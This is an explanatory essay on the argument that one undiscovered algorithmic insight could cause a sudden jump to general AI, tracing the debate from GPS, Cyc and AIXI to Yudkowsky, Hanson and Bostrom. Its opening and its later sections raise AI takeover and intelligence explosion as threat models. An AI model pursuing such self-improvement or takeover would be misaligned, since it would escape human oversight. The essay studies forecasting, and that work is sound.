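# The missing key insight argument for a sudden jump to general AI

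## What the argument claims

According to the missing key insight argument, general intelligence in machines depends on an algorithmic idea that nobody has found yet. When someone finds it, artificial intelligence (AI) will jump from weak to very strong.

The argument is one position in a long dispute over how suddenly powerful AI will arrive. A sudden arrival would leave little time to react and might put whoever had the new system far ahead of everyone else. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, asked whether advanced AI would let a small group of people, or the AI systems themselves, take over the world. Grace thought this could happen without a jump, but that it was less likely. Grace also found the debate disappointing because hardly anyone had changed anyone else's mind. This may be partly because people have used the same few words to mean different things.

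General AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that can learn and do roughly the full range of human mental work. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability, and most writers call it fast or slow by its length. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarizes a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which measures takeoff from human-level AI. In that chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018) uses "fast takeoff" to mean a breakthrough within a small group, as opposed to a continuous acceleration that many groups share. A takeoff can be short without containing a jump, for example if AI went from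 modest to overwhelming capability in two years along a smooth curve.

A key insight is an algorithmic idea that AI needs to get anywhere near general intelligence, and that would raise it far above its earlier level once found. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the argument, described insight in general more loosely in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), as knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, with Newton's calculus as the model. He also told a parable about creatures that evolve arithmetic piecemeal. They first become able to add 5 to things, later to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on until the special cases cover almost everything they meet, at which point there is no selection pressure to evolve addition in general. If the key insight argument is right, present AI is in roughly the same position as those creatures.

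The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's main opponent on this question, did not count two of AI's advantages, the speed of silicon and the ease of modifying code, as insights, because every competing team already has them. Hanson (2011) wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that what matters is how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are.

### How to measure a jump

A discontinuity is a single advance that lifts some measure of progress well above its past trend. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, reviews the arguments for one in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. The group measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. In its example, a 2007 advance in computer chess equaled a bit over five years of earlier progress.

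AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the arithmetic. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed anyway, so those come off:

(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95 years

Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress all at once does not count as a discontinuity. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years is moderate and one of at least 100 years is large. The chess jump is too small to be either. Nuclear weapons produced a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in the energy released per unit weight of explosive.

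These sizes depend heavily on what one measures. The same investigation found no clear sign that nuclear weapons were an advance in explosive power per dollar. The chess figure is also uncertain. AI Impacts' later *Historic trends in chess AI* puts what is apparently the same jump at four years and dates it to 2008. The ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another. Around that time, the association moved some programs to a much faster computer, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Both changes seem to have contributed to the jump. So even in a narrow field with good records, it is hard to tell how much of a jump came from better software.

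AI Impacts sets aside measures that start from zero, because by this method the first unit of anything counts as infinitely many years of progress. The number of general AIs, for example, will go from zero to one on a particular day, however gradual the progress leading up to it. The claim is therefore interesting only if it concerns a measure on which AI was already making progress, such as the share of paid work it can do or how well it turns resources into profit.

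### Five premises

A jump of this kind needs more than a missing idea. Laid out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A few general principles do most of the work of intelligence.
2. At least one of these principles is still undiscovered.
3. Systems without it are far weaker than systems with it, and nothing else can substitute for it.
4. It works at nearly full strength when someone first finds it.
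5. The hardware and data it needs are already plentiful.

Premise 1 makes a single discovery so valuable. If a valuable technology is simple, inventors will probably reach it in a few large steps. AI Impacts, which judged this argument weak, listed some reasons people give for thinking intelligence is simple: evolution found it relatively quickly, the mental moves a person needs to play the board game Go may be most of what a large class of intellectual work requires, and deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, may already be the general method. Without premise 1, intelligence is a large collection of separate abilities and a new idea improves only a few of them, so the discovery adds only incremental progress.

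The deep learning example supports premise 1 but contradicts premise 2. If researchers already have the general method and still lack general AI, they probably just need to build enough hardware to run it. People have traditionally expected hardware to bring continuous progress (AI Impacts notes that some argue otherwise). If hardware did cause a jump, that jump would not come from a new discovery.

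Premise 3 fails if a principle is missing but developers can work around it with brute computation, a huge store of memorized cases or some clumsy approximation. In that case, AI will already be strong by the time someone finds the proper method, which will make it cheaper or somewhat better. The premise is easy to underrate because it rules out every possible workaround, including ones nobody has tried, so showing that today's systems lack some human ability isn't enough to establish it.

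Premise 4 concerns how well an idea works when it is first discovered. The first firearms were in many ways worse weapons than crossbows, and gunsmiths took centuries to make them decisively better. Powered flight improved more suddenly. In their exchange about *Takeoff speeds*, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about which pattern to expect from AI, and Yudkowsky pointed out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aircraft, but none that flew at a fifth of the speed. If the key insight works as poorly at first as early guns did, it could still matter more than any other idea in the history of AI, but AI would improve visibly over years instead of jumping.

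The last premise is that unused computing power will already be available when the discovery comes. Writers on AI call computing power that existing algorithms cannot exploit a hardware overhang. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* measures one in chess, using Stockfish 8, a modern program with a rating of about 3,400. When the experimenter cut its compute to the level of a 1997 personal computer, it still played at about 3,000. By the experimenter's estimate, it would have matched Garry Kasparov, then world champion, on a 1994 PC, three years before IBM beat him with a supercomputer. The essay puts the overhang at about ten years. Stockfish 8 would have caused a sensation if it had appeared in 1994. But better software did not arrive suddenly, and chess ratings rose at a fairly regular pace between 1984 and 2018, so the spare hardware alone produced no great leap.

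If the overhang is absent, whoever finds the insight must first buy or build the machines, so chip production and budgets limit the speed of progress. The same applies to data. Bostrom suggested that a new human-level system might improve a great deal by quickly reading the whole internet. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion asked why such a system would not have read most of the internet already, while it was less intelligent and still learning to read. A possible reply is that systems below some level can't usefully read until the missing idea is in place, but this assumes a sharp difference between having the idea and lacking it, which is premise 3 again. AI Impacts argues similarly that if more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it, unless something such as a new algorithm had suddenly opened the opportunity. Premise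 5 therefore gives little independent support for a jump, and mainly concerns how large the jump would be if the other premises held.

### Average or product

Much of the disagreement over premises 3 and 4 is about how the parts of a mind combine, which a toy calculation can illustrate. Suppose that general intelligence has ten components, each scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (perfect). Nine are perfect and the tenth is the missing insight. Capability might be the average of the ten scores or their product.

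| Score of the tenth component | Capability if it is the average | Capability if it is the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

If capability is the average, a system with nine perfect parts and nothing in the tenth place already scores 0.9, and the last discovery adds little. If it is the product, the same system scores 0. Researchers could spend decades perfecting the nine parts and see no result, then add the tenth and go straight to 1. (Zero is an exaggeration, since AI without the insight does plenty of useful things. With 0.01 in its place, the final discovery still multiplies capability by a hundred.)

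Yudkowsky relied on something like the product rule in his exchange with Christiano. He argued that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights behind a later system need not have 95% of the later system's intelligence. That seems logically correct, but it doesn't show which rule real minds follow, and the rule could well differ from one task to another.

The product rule alone doesn't produce a jump either. If the tenth component arrives in crude form, at 0.1, and improves to 0.3, 0.6 and then 1, with two years between stages, capability under the product rule follows the same path. Its largest single step is the last one, 0.4. The trend from 0.1 to 0.6 is 0.125 a year, so that step equals 3.2 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the two years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 1.2 years, which AI Impacts would not record even as a moderate one. The calculation is the same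 whether the crude version is an early form of the insight (so premise 4 fails) or an unrelated workaround (so premise 3 fails).

The size of the jump also depends on the other nine components. If each is at 0.8 rather than 1, their product is about 0.13, so a perfect tenth component raises the system from 0 to 0.13, which is a jump but still far from very strong AI. The key insight has its full effect only if it comes after nearly everything else is in place. Bostrom's version includes this condition, since he thought that progress in algorithms might become very easy if researchers found a single last key insight when much else was ready.

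Overall capability might also depend on the better of two approaches instead of a combination of parts. Suppose an established method is stuck at 0.5 while a newer one climbs from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Someone who watches only the best available system sees 0.5 three times in a row and then a rapid rise. Bostrom described this possibility as well. The observer would be surprised and might look for a brilliant idea to explain the rise, although the newer method improved by the same amount at every stage.

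### A separate route: AI that improves AI

People often confuse the key insight argument with recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI so that each gain speeds the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the research organisation Forethought, quotes the statistician I. J. Good's classic statement of the idea. Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at intellectual work could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Forethought uses the term broadly enough to include the stage at which humans still do almost all the work.

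Nothing in that process requires a missing idea. Yudkowsky, who listed insight and self-reinforcing cycles as separate sources of discontinuity, illustrated cycles with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. The important number is *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Below 1 the reaction dies away. Enrico Fermi calculated that the pile would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. With layer 57 in place and the control rods far enough out, *k* came to 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. The last layer needed no new physics. It took a feedback process over a threshold. (Yudkowsky conceded that AI would behave less regularly, because a programmer, human or machine, can't apply the same improvement to the same code twice.)

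An intelligence explosion may not be a discontinuity in the strict sense. AI Impacts observes that each step would be only a little faster than the one before, though from the outside the result might look much like a jump.

The two routes can combine. Hanson, describing the position he opposed, imagined a team that finds one powerful insight and builds an AI around it. The AI then finds further insights faster than all the other teams together, and rebuilds itself each time. He added that a sufficiently powerful first insight might achieve the same result in one step, which is the key insight argument in its pure form. Distinguishing this argument from recursive self-improvement matters for judging evidence. If AI systems take on more and more of AI research and progress speeds up accordingly, that is evidence for recursive self-improvement, but it leaves open whether any principle was missing.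 A new algorithm that lifted AI far above its trend within months would be evidence for the key insight argument, even if human researchers devised it without help from AI.

Most people who reject premise 1 hold the many-components view, that intelligence consists of many separately acquired parts, none of them decisive. Those who accept that the principles are few but think researchers already have them tend towards the scaling hypothesis, that known, simple learning methods become generally intelligent given enough computing power and data.

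## 1956 to 2007: one general principle or many parts

People disagreed about premise 1, that a few general principles account for most of intelligence, long before anyone argued about takeoff. AI became a field at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By the end of 1958 two attendees, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, were describing a program called the General Problem Solver (GPS). Thirty years later Marvin Minsky, who had helped organize the workshop, wrote that intelligence rests on no single principle.

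### The search for a general method

GPS used a method called means-ends analysis. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) explains it with the example of a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the parent's current state and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car won't start without a new battery, so getting one becomes a smaller problem that the parent can approach in the same way. GPS compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference, and looked in a table for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If the operation's conditions weren't met, GPS made meeting them a new goal and repeated the process. The method looked general because none of these steps refers to a particular subject.

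The weakness of GPS was that it left much of the thinking to a person, who had to choose how to represent each problem, list the operations, record in the table which differences each one reduced, and rank the differences by difficulty. By 1969 Newell and George Ernst had GPS working on eleven kinds of task, but these were small and well defined, like the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and on larger problems the search became unmanageable. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell focused increasingly on the limitations and inflexibilities that kept GPS and related programs from becoming a general theory of mind. He kept pursuing generality, and spent his last decade on a successor called Soar.

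GPS's failure shows only that means-ends analysis was not the key insight. But people often reason this way, and the method alone gave a machine little ability. So a principle can be general and correct and still not meet premise 1, which requires it to account for most of a machine's intelligence.

In slides from late in his career, John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", asked when human-level AI would arrive and answered, "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He thought the date was unpredictable because most likely "we need fundamental new ideas", and nobody can predict when those will come. This is premise 2 almost word for word, but it isn't the whole argument, because McCarthy wrote of ideas in the plural, and needing several is compatible with decades of steady improvement as they arrive one at a time.

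Other researchers looked for the missing idea in the brain. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, consists of one kind of small vertical unit, repeated many times. On this view, the areas for sight, touch and movement differ mainly in what they connect to. In a later review, Mountcastle called the unit module and the distributed system "a new principle of brain organization". Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot handheld computer, made a stronger claim in a 2004 book. He credited Mountcastle with the conclusion that every region of the cortex performs a common algorithm. The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* objects that Mountcastle claimed only a similar processing function.

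The key insight argument needs the stronger reading, that all of the cortex runs one algorithm. If so, evolution found a single good trick and copied it, and engineers might copy it too. If the units are merely built alike, they could be like identical memory chips that hold completely different programs, and most of the power would be in what the units have learned. Hawkins bet on the first possibility. The computer scientist Peter Kassan recounts in a skeptical essay that newspapers across the United States announced Hawkins's new company in March 2005. It aimed to reach human-level AI through neuroscience.

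### An ideal agent in one line

The purest version of the single-principle view came from mathematics. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out a rule for predicting any sequence of data. It averages the predictions of every computer program that would have produced the data so far, halving a program's weight for every extra bit of length. A 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. Solomonoff later proved that if any computable process generates the data, the predictor's total expected squared error stays finite however long the sequence runs, with a bound that depends on the length of the shortest program for that process.

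In 2000 Marcus Hutter turned this predictor into an agent called AIXI. At every step AIXI picks the plan that maximizes

Σ 2^(−length of q) × (total reward from the plan if q is the true environment)

The sum runs over every program q that fits what the agent has done and observed so far. A plan specifies what to do after each possible future observation. That one line defines an agent that could learn chess or physics from scratch if rewarded for doing so.

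No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and no general procedure can tell which of them will ever produce an output. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs of at most *l* bits running for at most *t* steps. Its computing time per decision grows as *t* × 2^*l*. At 300 bits, or about 38 characters of plain text, 2^*l* is around 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

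AIXI shows that an ideal agent has a short definition, but this is weak evidence that a working mind is simple. Perfect chess also has a short definition (follow every line of play to its end and choose the move with the best result you can force), yet chess programmers still had nearly all their work to do. The hard part is making good decisions with limited compute. The shortcuts for that might be one elegant method or many clumsy ones, and the mathematics of AIXI isn't evidence for either.

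AIXI counts somewhat against premise 3, which says that nothing can substitute for the missing principle. With unlimited compute, Hutter's method would already be enough for general AI.

### "There is no trick"

Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes a mind made of many small agents, none of them intelligent. In its best-known example, a child stacks blocks. An agent called Builder only switches on other agents, which find a block, get it and put it on the tower. These in turn depend on agents for seeing, grasping and moving. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section near the end, Minsky asked what magical trick makes people intelligent and answered, "The trick is that there is no trick." He thought intelligence came from the great diversity of a mind's parts.

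The argument for many parts is largely biological. *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003), by Minsky's student Push Singh, opens with a passage that describes the brain as thousands of specialized subsystems produced by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. According to the passage, it is therefore a mistake to study the brain as a particle physicist would, by looking for the simplest unifying conception. This is plausible, but it concerns how evolution built one intelligent system, and engineers might have a simpler route.

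Roger Schank, who worked on programs that understand stories, came to a similar view through trying to make AI useful. In *Where's the AI?* (1991), he made fun of what he called the magic bullet view. In one version of it, somebody in a garage discovers a technique and puts it into a machine, which becomes intelligent. Schank attributed this belief, which is very close to the key insight argument, to venture capitalists and to strangers who wrote him letters.

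Schank's own experience had been different. FRUMP, a 1978 program that extracted the gist of news stories, covered about fifty domains and succeeded on about 75% of the stories in them. Schank's lab hired people to code more knowledge into it for a sponsor in the Defense Department, but after a year it was only slightly more robust. ATRANS, a much narrower relative that read bank-transfer messages, did go into use, but only after roughly thirty person-years of work, which included handling the many ways to abbreviate the names of banks.

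Schank concluded that AI is mostly hard work, which seems right about ATRANS. The FRUMP episode fits the many-components view less well, because if the program had mainly lacked knowledge, a year of adding knowledge should have helped more.

### Eurisko and the knowledge principle

Douglas Lenat made the most determined attempt to build AI out of many parts, but he had started with something that looked like a key insight. His program AM (1976) began with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try and which results are interesting. By applying the heuristics, it arrived at ideas such as prime numbers. Haase (1987) recalled in *Discovery Systems* that AM, with amazingly simple methods, "seemed to bring the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep", but no automated super-mathematicians followed.

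In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed AM's limit to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the new fields it uncovered. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, was meant to remedy this by treating heuristics as another field to explore. It ran for several thousand hours of processor time in half a dozen domains. With a good deal of help from Lenat, it designed fleets that won a national tournament of a space war game in 1981 and again in 1982. Its progress then tapered off, as AM's had.

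The first of two explanations is about representation. AM worked by making small changes to short pieces of code, and a small change to the code for a mathematical concept often gives another sensible concept. The same kind of change to a heuristic nearly always gives nonsense. Haase took from Lenat's work the design lesson that a discovery program needs a close match between the form of its representations and their meaning.

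Lenat acted on the other explanation, which is about knowledge. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that the two programs probably had enough methods but started with too little knowledge, like a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the trees. They had expected processor time to be the limit. Eurisko's failure doesn't show which explanation is right, though Hanson later used Lenat's to argue against Yudkowsky.

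Edward Feigenbaum had reached the same position through expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The two men's knowledge principle holds that a system performs at a high level "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". Their main example was Dendral, a program that works out the structure of molecules. For the formula C20H43N, the limits of three-dimensional space alone allow 42,867,912 candidate structures. Rules about valences cut these to 14,715,814, mass-spectrometry heuristics to 1,284,792, basic chemistry to 1,074,648, and rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data to one.

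This is strong evidence that knowledge can replace search. It is weaker evidence that no single component is decisive, because the first three additions shrank the list by a factor of 40 and the last shrank it by a factor of a million. But that last addition was a set of rules for reading one laboratory instrument, not a general insight.

Lenat and Feigenbaum also denied premise 2 outright. They hypothesized that intelligent behavior needs no sophisticated control structure that researchers don't yet know about, and they mocked the wish for "a Secret Ingredient for intelligence". But they still expected learning to speed up as knowledge accumulated, since a system that knows more can learn more quickly. Researchers would first enter a large body of knowledge by hand, then the machine would learn faster by reading, and finally it would make discoveries of its own. The many-components view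 can therefore predict a sharp rise too, without a missing key insight.

### What became of Cyc

Lenat had already begun the first stage in 1984 with a project called Cyc. His team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and encoded what each writer assumed the reader knew. For example, if people burn coke to turn ore into metal, then coke and ore must each be worth less than metal. Expert systems lacked this sort of common sense. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin-disease program deciding that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles.

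Their estimate of the job was surprisingly small. Minsky had guessed that a person stores four lasting memories an hour, or 800,000 over the roughly 200,000 hours of growing up. Two other estimates also came out near a million. Yuxi Liu, the historian of the project, gives the eventual totals in an essay excerpted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai 2025).

| | Forecast by Lenat and Feigenbaum | Outcome according to Liu |
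|---|---|---|
| Size | Under 1 million frames | About 30 million assertions |
| Labor | About 200 person-years | 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | About $50 million | $200 million |

The first row exaggerates the overrun, because one frame holds many assertions. A project can cost four times its budget and still succeed. Cyc's more serious failure was never reaching the second stage, in which it would learn mainly by reading. Lenat repeatedly predicted that the breakthrough was close.

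Cyc did find paying users. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among them, and an engineer from the project's early years credits it with techniques for reasoning at scale and representing context. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc flagged possible insider dealing by inferring that two people knew each other, because an organizational chart showed they had once sat next to each other. At the time, staff were still interviewing experts to add knowledge. According to Liu's essay, as republished by Neon Vagabond, the company was funded entirely by commercial work from 2016, and every known commercial use relied on standard methods.

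Lenat, who died in 2023, argued near the end of his life that language models should incorporate something like Cyc. By then those models had learned a great deal from text without starting from a hand-built store of common sense.

Cyc is strong evidence against the idea that people can write down the parts of intelligence by hand, as logical statements, until the machine can take over. Richard Sutton later criticized hand-built knowledge in general. Cyc is much weaker evidence against the view that intelligence consists of a great many parts, because a machine could acquire them in some other way. In 1987, McCarthy pointed out that Mycin, an expert system for infections, had no notion of events occurring in time, and asked whether more rules could supply one or whether somebody would have to rewrite the program on a new foundation. If such rewrites are repeatedly needed, accumulating knowledge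 also depends on new ideas, though probably on many of them.

### The forecasts in 2007

In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum allowed about a decade for hand-coding knowledge and another for learning through language, which would have produced a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge by about 2007. In 2007, Cyc was still at the hand-coding stage. In a March 2006 talk, recorded in *The Voice of the Turtle*, Lenat went through ten factors that had held AI back. Dr. Dobb's Journal (2007) still counted Minsky and Lenat among the promoters of the symbolic approach, but it also quoted Terry Winograd, who had written one of its most famous programs, calling the approach a dead end.

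The single-principle side had made fewer claims that could be tested by then. A forecast of 5 to 500 years is hard to get wrong, AIXI came with no forecast of when general AI would arrive, and Hawkins's company, at two years old, was too new to judge.

McCarthy agreed with Lenat and Feigenbaum that bigger neural nets would not be enough. Lenat and Feigenbaum listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among wishes that do not come true. In his slides, McCarthy asked whether a further thousandfold increase in computer speed, more axioms in Cyc, or bigger neural nets would produce human-level AI, and he answered "No."

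## 2008 to 2014: Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom on undiscovered insights

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky, who wrote for the same blog, argued about whether a single AI project could pull ahead of the rest of the world within weeks. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their posts and the transcript of a second debate, held live in 2011. "Foom" was their word for the sudden local rise that Yudkowsky expected.

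Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed a rapidly improving set of computer tools in 1962. In 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the tools never made his team radically productive, even at improving them. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

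Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his team's output did not improve the team's own abilities enough, which is a point about recursive self-improvement. A better mouse, for example, doesn't make its designer smarter. The key insight argument corresponds instead to Hanson's list, in the same exchange, of conditions under which the best competitor gets far ahead of the rest. One condition was "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Leaks and shared standards work against a lead because they let rivals copy. A large insight is therefore enough to make AI as a whole jump, but it must also be hard to copy to put one team far ahead.

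### Architecture and content

The two men framed the dispute in terms of architecture and content. Architecture is how a thinking system represents things, learns and decides, whatever the subject. Content is the particular knowledge and skills the system holds. In Cyc, the machinery for drawing inferences is architecture and the millions of assertions are content. The two are often hard to separate. In a neural network, the layout and the training method are architecture and the numbers set by training are content, but some of those numbers may amount to general ways of reasoning.

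In 2011, Hanson asked how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights about architecture are. He expected superintelligent machines eventually, but thought their abilities would come mainly from vast content and computing power.

In 2008 he had also suggested that insights follow something like a power law, with many narrow in scope and a few broad. Such a distribution could favor either Hanson or Yudkowsky, depending on the exponent. Suppose the smallest insight is worth 1 and the chance that an insight is worth more than *x* is 1/*x*^*a*. If *a* is 2 and there are a thousand insights, the best one typically supplies 2 or 3% of their total value. If *a* is 0.5, the best one supplies more than half of the total on average, and adding more insights doesn't reduce that share.

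Hanson later offered some evidence for the milder kind of distribution. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he pointed out that the most cited papers in every field receive a fairly small share of citations, and that the performance of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly. Citations are a poor measure of a paper's impact on ability, because each later paper that builds on it cites it once, whether it doubled a system's ability or improved it by 1%. The locomotives are better evidence, but they are only one technology.

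### Yudkowsky's six reasons

*Debating Yudkowsky* lists the six reasons that Yudkowsky gave in 2011 for expecting very powerful insights to remain undiscovered, with Hanson's replies.

| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others (the common factor behind IQ). | Mating between similar people, tasks that support one another, or a general resource in brain chemistry could produce this. Clever people need not have a design feature that others lack. |
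| Human reasoning has many specific failings. | Every mind trades accuracy for speed and cost, and it isn't clear that the failings do much harm in typical real choices. Cheaper computing will make minds more reliable without a new architecture. |
| Humans completely dominate chimpanzees. | Humans accumulated insights through culture, which gives only minor benefits until there is enough support for it. |
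| Chimpanzees can't work as scientists in human society. | Many humans can't either, and there is little reason to think their architecture is different. |
| People invented science, which allowed progress in many fields. | Science needed enough people and communication. Earlier attempts were probably too small, and nobody's brain had to change. |
| Researchers who aim at general AI focus on architecture and share little content. | Most AI researchers collect small insights, and academia discourages the large projects that would integrate a lot of content. |

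The researchers' focus on architecture is weak evidence that a key insight is missing, since it mostly shows what they hoped to find. Yudkowsky gave more weight to the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him as saying that human evolution "lightly" suggests a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added".

A mind made of many separate parts could produce the IQ factor, so the factor doesn't prove that intelligence depends mostly on a few general principles. Suppose a brain has 100 independent modules and each task draws on 60 of them, chosen at random, with performance equal to the sum of their strengths. Two tasks then share 36 modules on average, so people's scores on them correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6, even though no module is general. Hanson made this argument in 2014, without the numbers. The IQ factor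 also comes from differences among people, who all have the same basic design, so it can't show how much a change of design would achieve.

The invention of science seems to be better evidence for Yudkowsky, because science is a general method that sped up discovery in fields that otherwise have little in common. Hanson was right that it required no change to the brain, but this means only that people can learn a very broad insight as content. The key insight argument hardly depends on whether the insight is part of a system's design or a procedure the system has learned. But science is a bad example of a jump, because it took generations to produce results in most fields, while premise 4 says that the insight works at nearly full strength when someone first finds it.

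### Hanson's five reasons

Hanson had five reasons for thinking that powerful architectural insights are rare:

- According to research on innovation, most value comes from many small innovations. Broad ones are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them. Intelligence covers nearly all mental tasks, so an innovation that improved all of it would be extremely broad.
- Whatever first set humans apart did not immediately let them support a larger population. It only made that ability grow faster, and the same was true of farming and industry. Hanson concluded that the important changes were better ways of spreading innovations.
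- Older AI researchers generally regard new architectures as rearrangements of old ones.
- Lenat had concluded from Eurisko, the program whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected, that the main obstacle was content.
- Most successes in AI came when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods harder. Recent ones, such as IBM's quiz-show winner Watson, also came from combining many small contributions.

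By 2016, Hanson had expanded his case against a sudden local rise to fifteen reasons, and he compared such a rise to the plot of a super-villain comic book. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduced the passage and called Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea. But Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who complained that the studies Hanson cited were much less conclusive than his flat assertions suggested.

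The opinion of older researchers is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's position than it seems. If nobody had found the key insight, then none of the architectures anyone had tried contained it, and all of them would have seemed to matter only modestly. The long failure to find it is still modest evidence that it doesn't exist. Suppose someone in 1960 thought there was a 50% chance that a key insight existed and, if it did, a 50% chance that researchers would find it within fifty years. Fifty years without success should lower that person's probability that it exists from 50% to about 33%.

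The research on innovation is stronger evidence. Averages alone can't rule out an exception such as nuclear weapons, but Hanson added that broad ideas usually depend on many small supporting ones, which bears directly on premise 4. If the great idea needs a hundred minor improvements before it works well, AI will improve over years as people make them. The best response is that researchers may have already made most of those improvements while working on something else.

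The point about hardware held up best after 2012. But it supports the scaling hypothesis more than the many-components view, because the old methods needed bigger machines rather than more components.

### Returns on cognitive investment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked more broadly how much an AI gains from working to improve its own thinking. He described three possibilities, which he labeled with *k*, the multiplication factor of a nuclear pile.

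With *k* below 1, the process dies out. Suppose an AI's gain from *w* units of work is only the logarithm of *w*, because easy improvements run out and further ones take exponentially more work. Using base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work yield a gain of 3. Reinvesting that gain brings the total work to 1,003 units but raises the gain only to about 3.001, and further rounds add practically nothing.

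If *k* is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, and each system contributes only a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. If *k* is well above 1, one system improves itself faster than anyone can respond.

In the nuclear comparison, the delay before each gain also matters. About 0.6% of the neutrons in the Chicago pile came late, from the slow breakdown of fission products. Without them *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so it grew at the pace of the late neutrons, doubling every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI would wait longer for an improvement that requires a new chip factory than for one that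 comes from rewriting its own code. Yudkowsky meant this as an illustration and said he was not arguing by analogy.

On this account, a modest insight would be enough if it moved *k* from just below 1 to well above it. It would not have to take AI from weak to very strong by itself, but further ideas would have to follow. As Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008, nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus that is twice as powerful. His main evidence for high returns was that human evolution did not need exponentially more selection to produce further substantial gains in intelligence, though in a footnote he called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He presented the size of the returns as an open problem, and proposed that each side write down its return curves so that historical evidence could rule some of them out.

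### Bostrom's version

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the speed of progress as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

The rate of progress equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress is therefore four times as fast if effort doubles and recalcitrance halves. *Superintelligence 6* describes this equation as true by definition, and Bostrom called it merely qualitative until someone specifies how to measure the quantities.

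The chapter gives the key insight argument in a single sentence, as an example of how recalcitrance could be extremely low. If human-level AI is delayed for a long time because programmers are missing one insight, then finding it might take AI from below human level to far above it without stopping in between. The argument depends on the long delay, which gives researchers time to get nearly everything else ready. Bostrom offered this as a possibility and did not assign it a probability.

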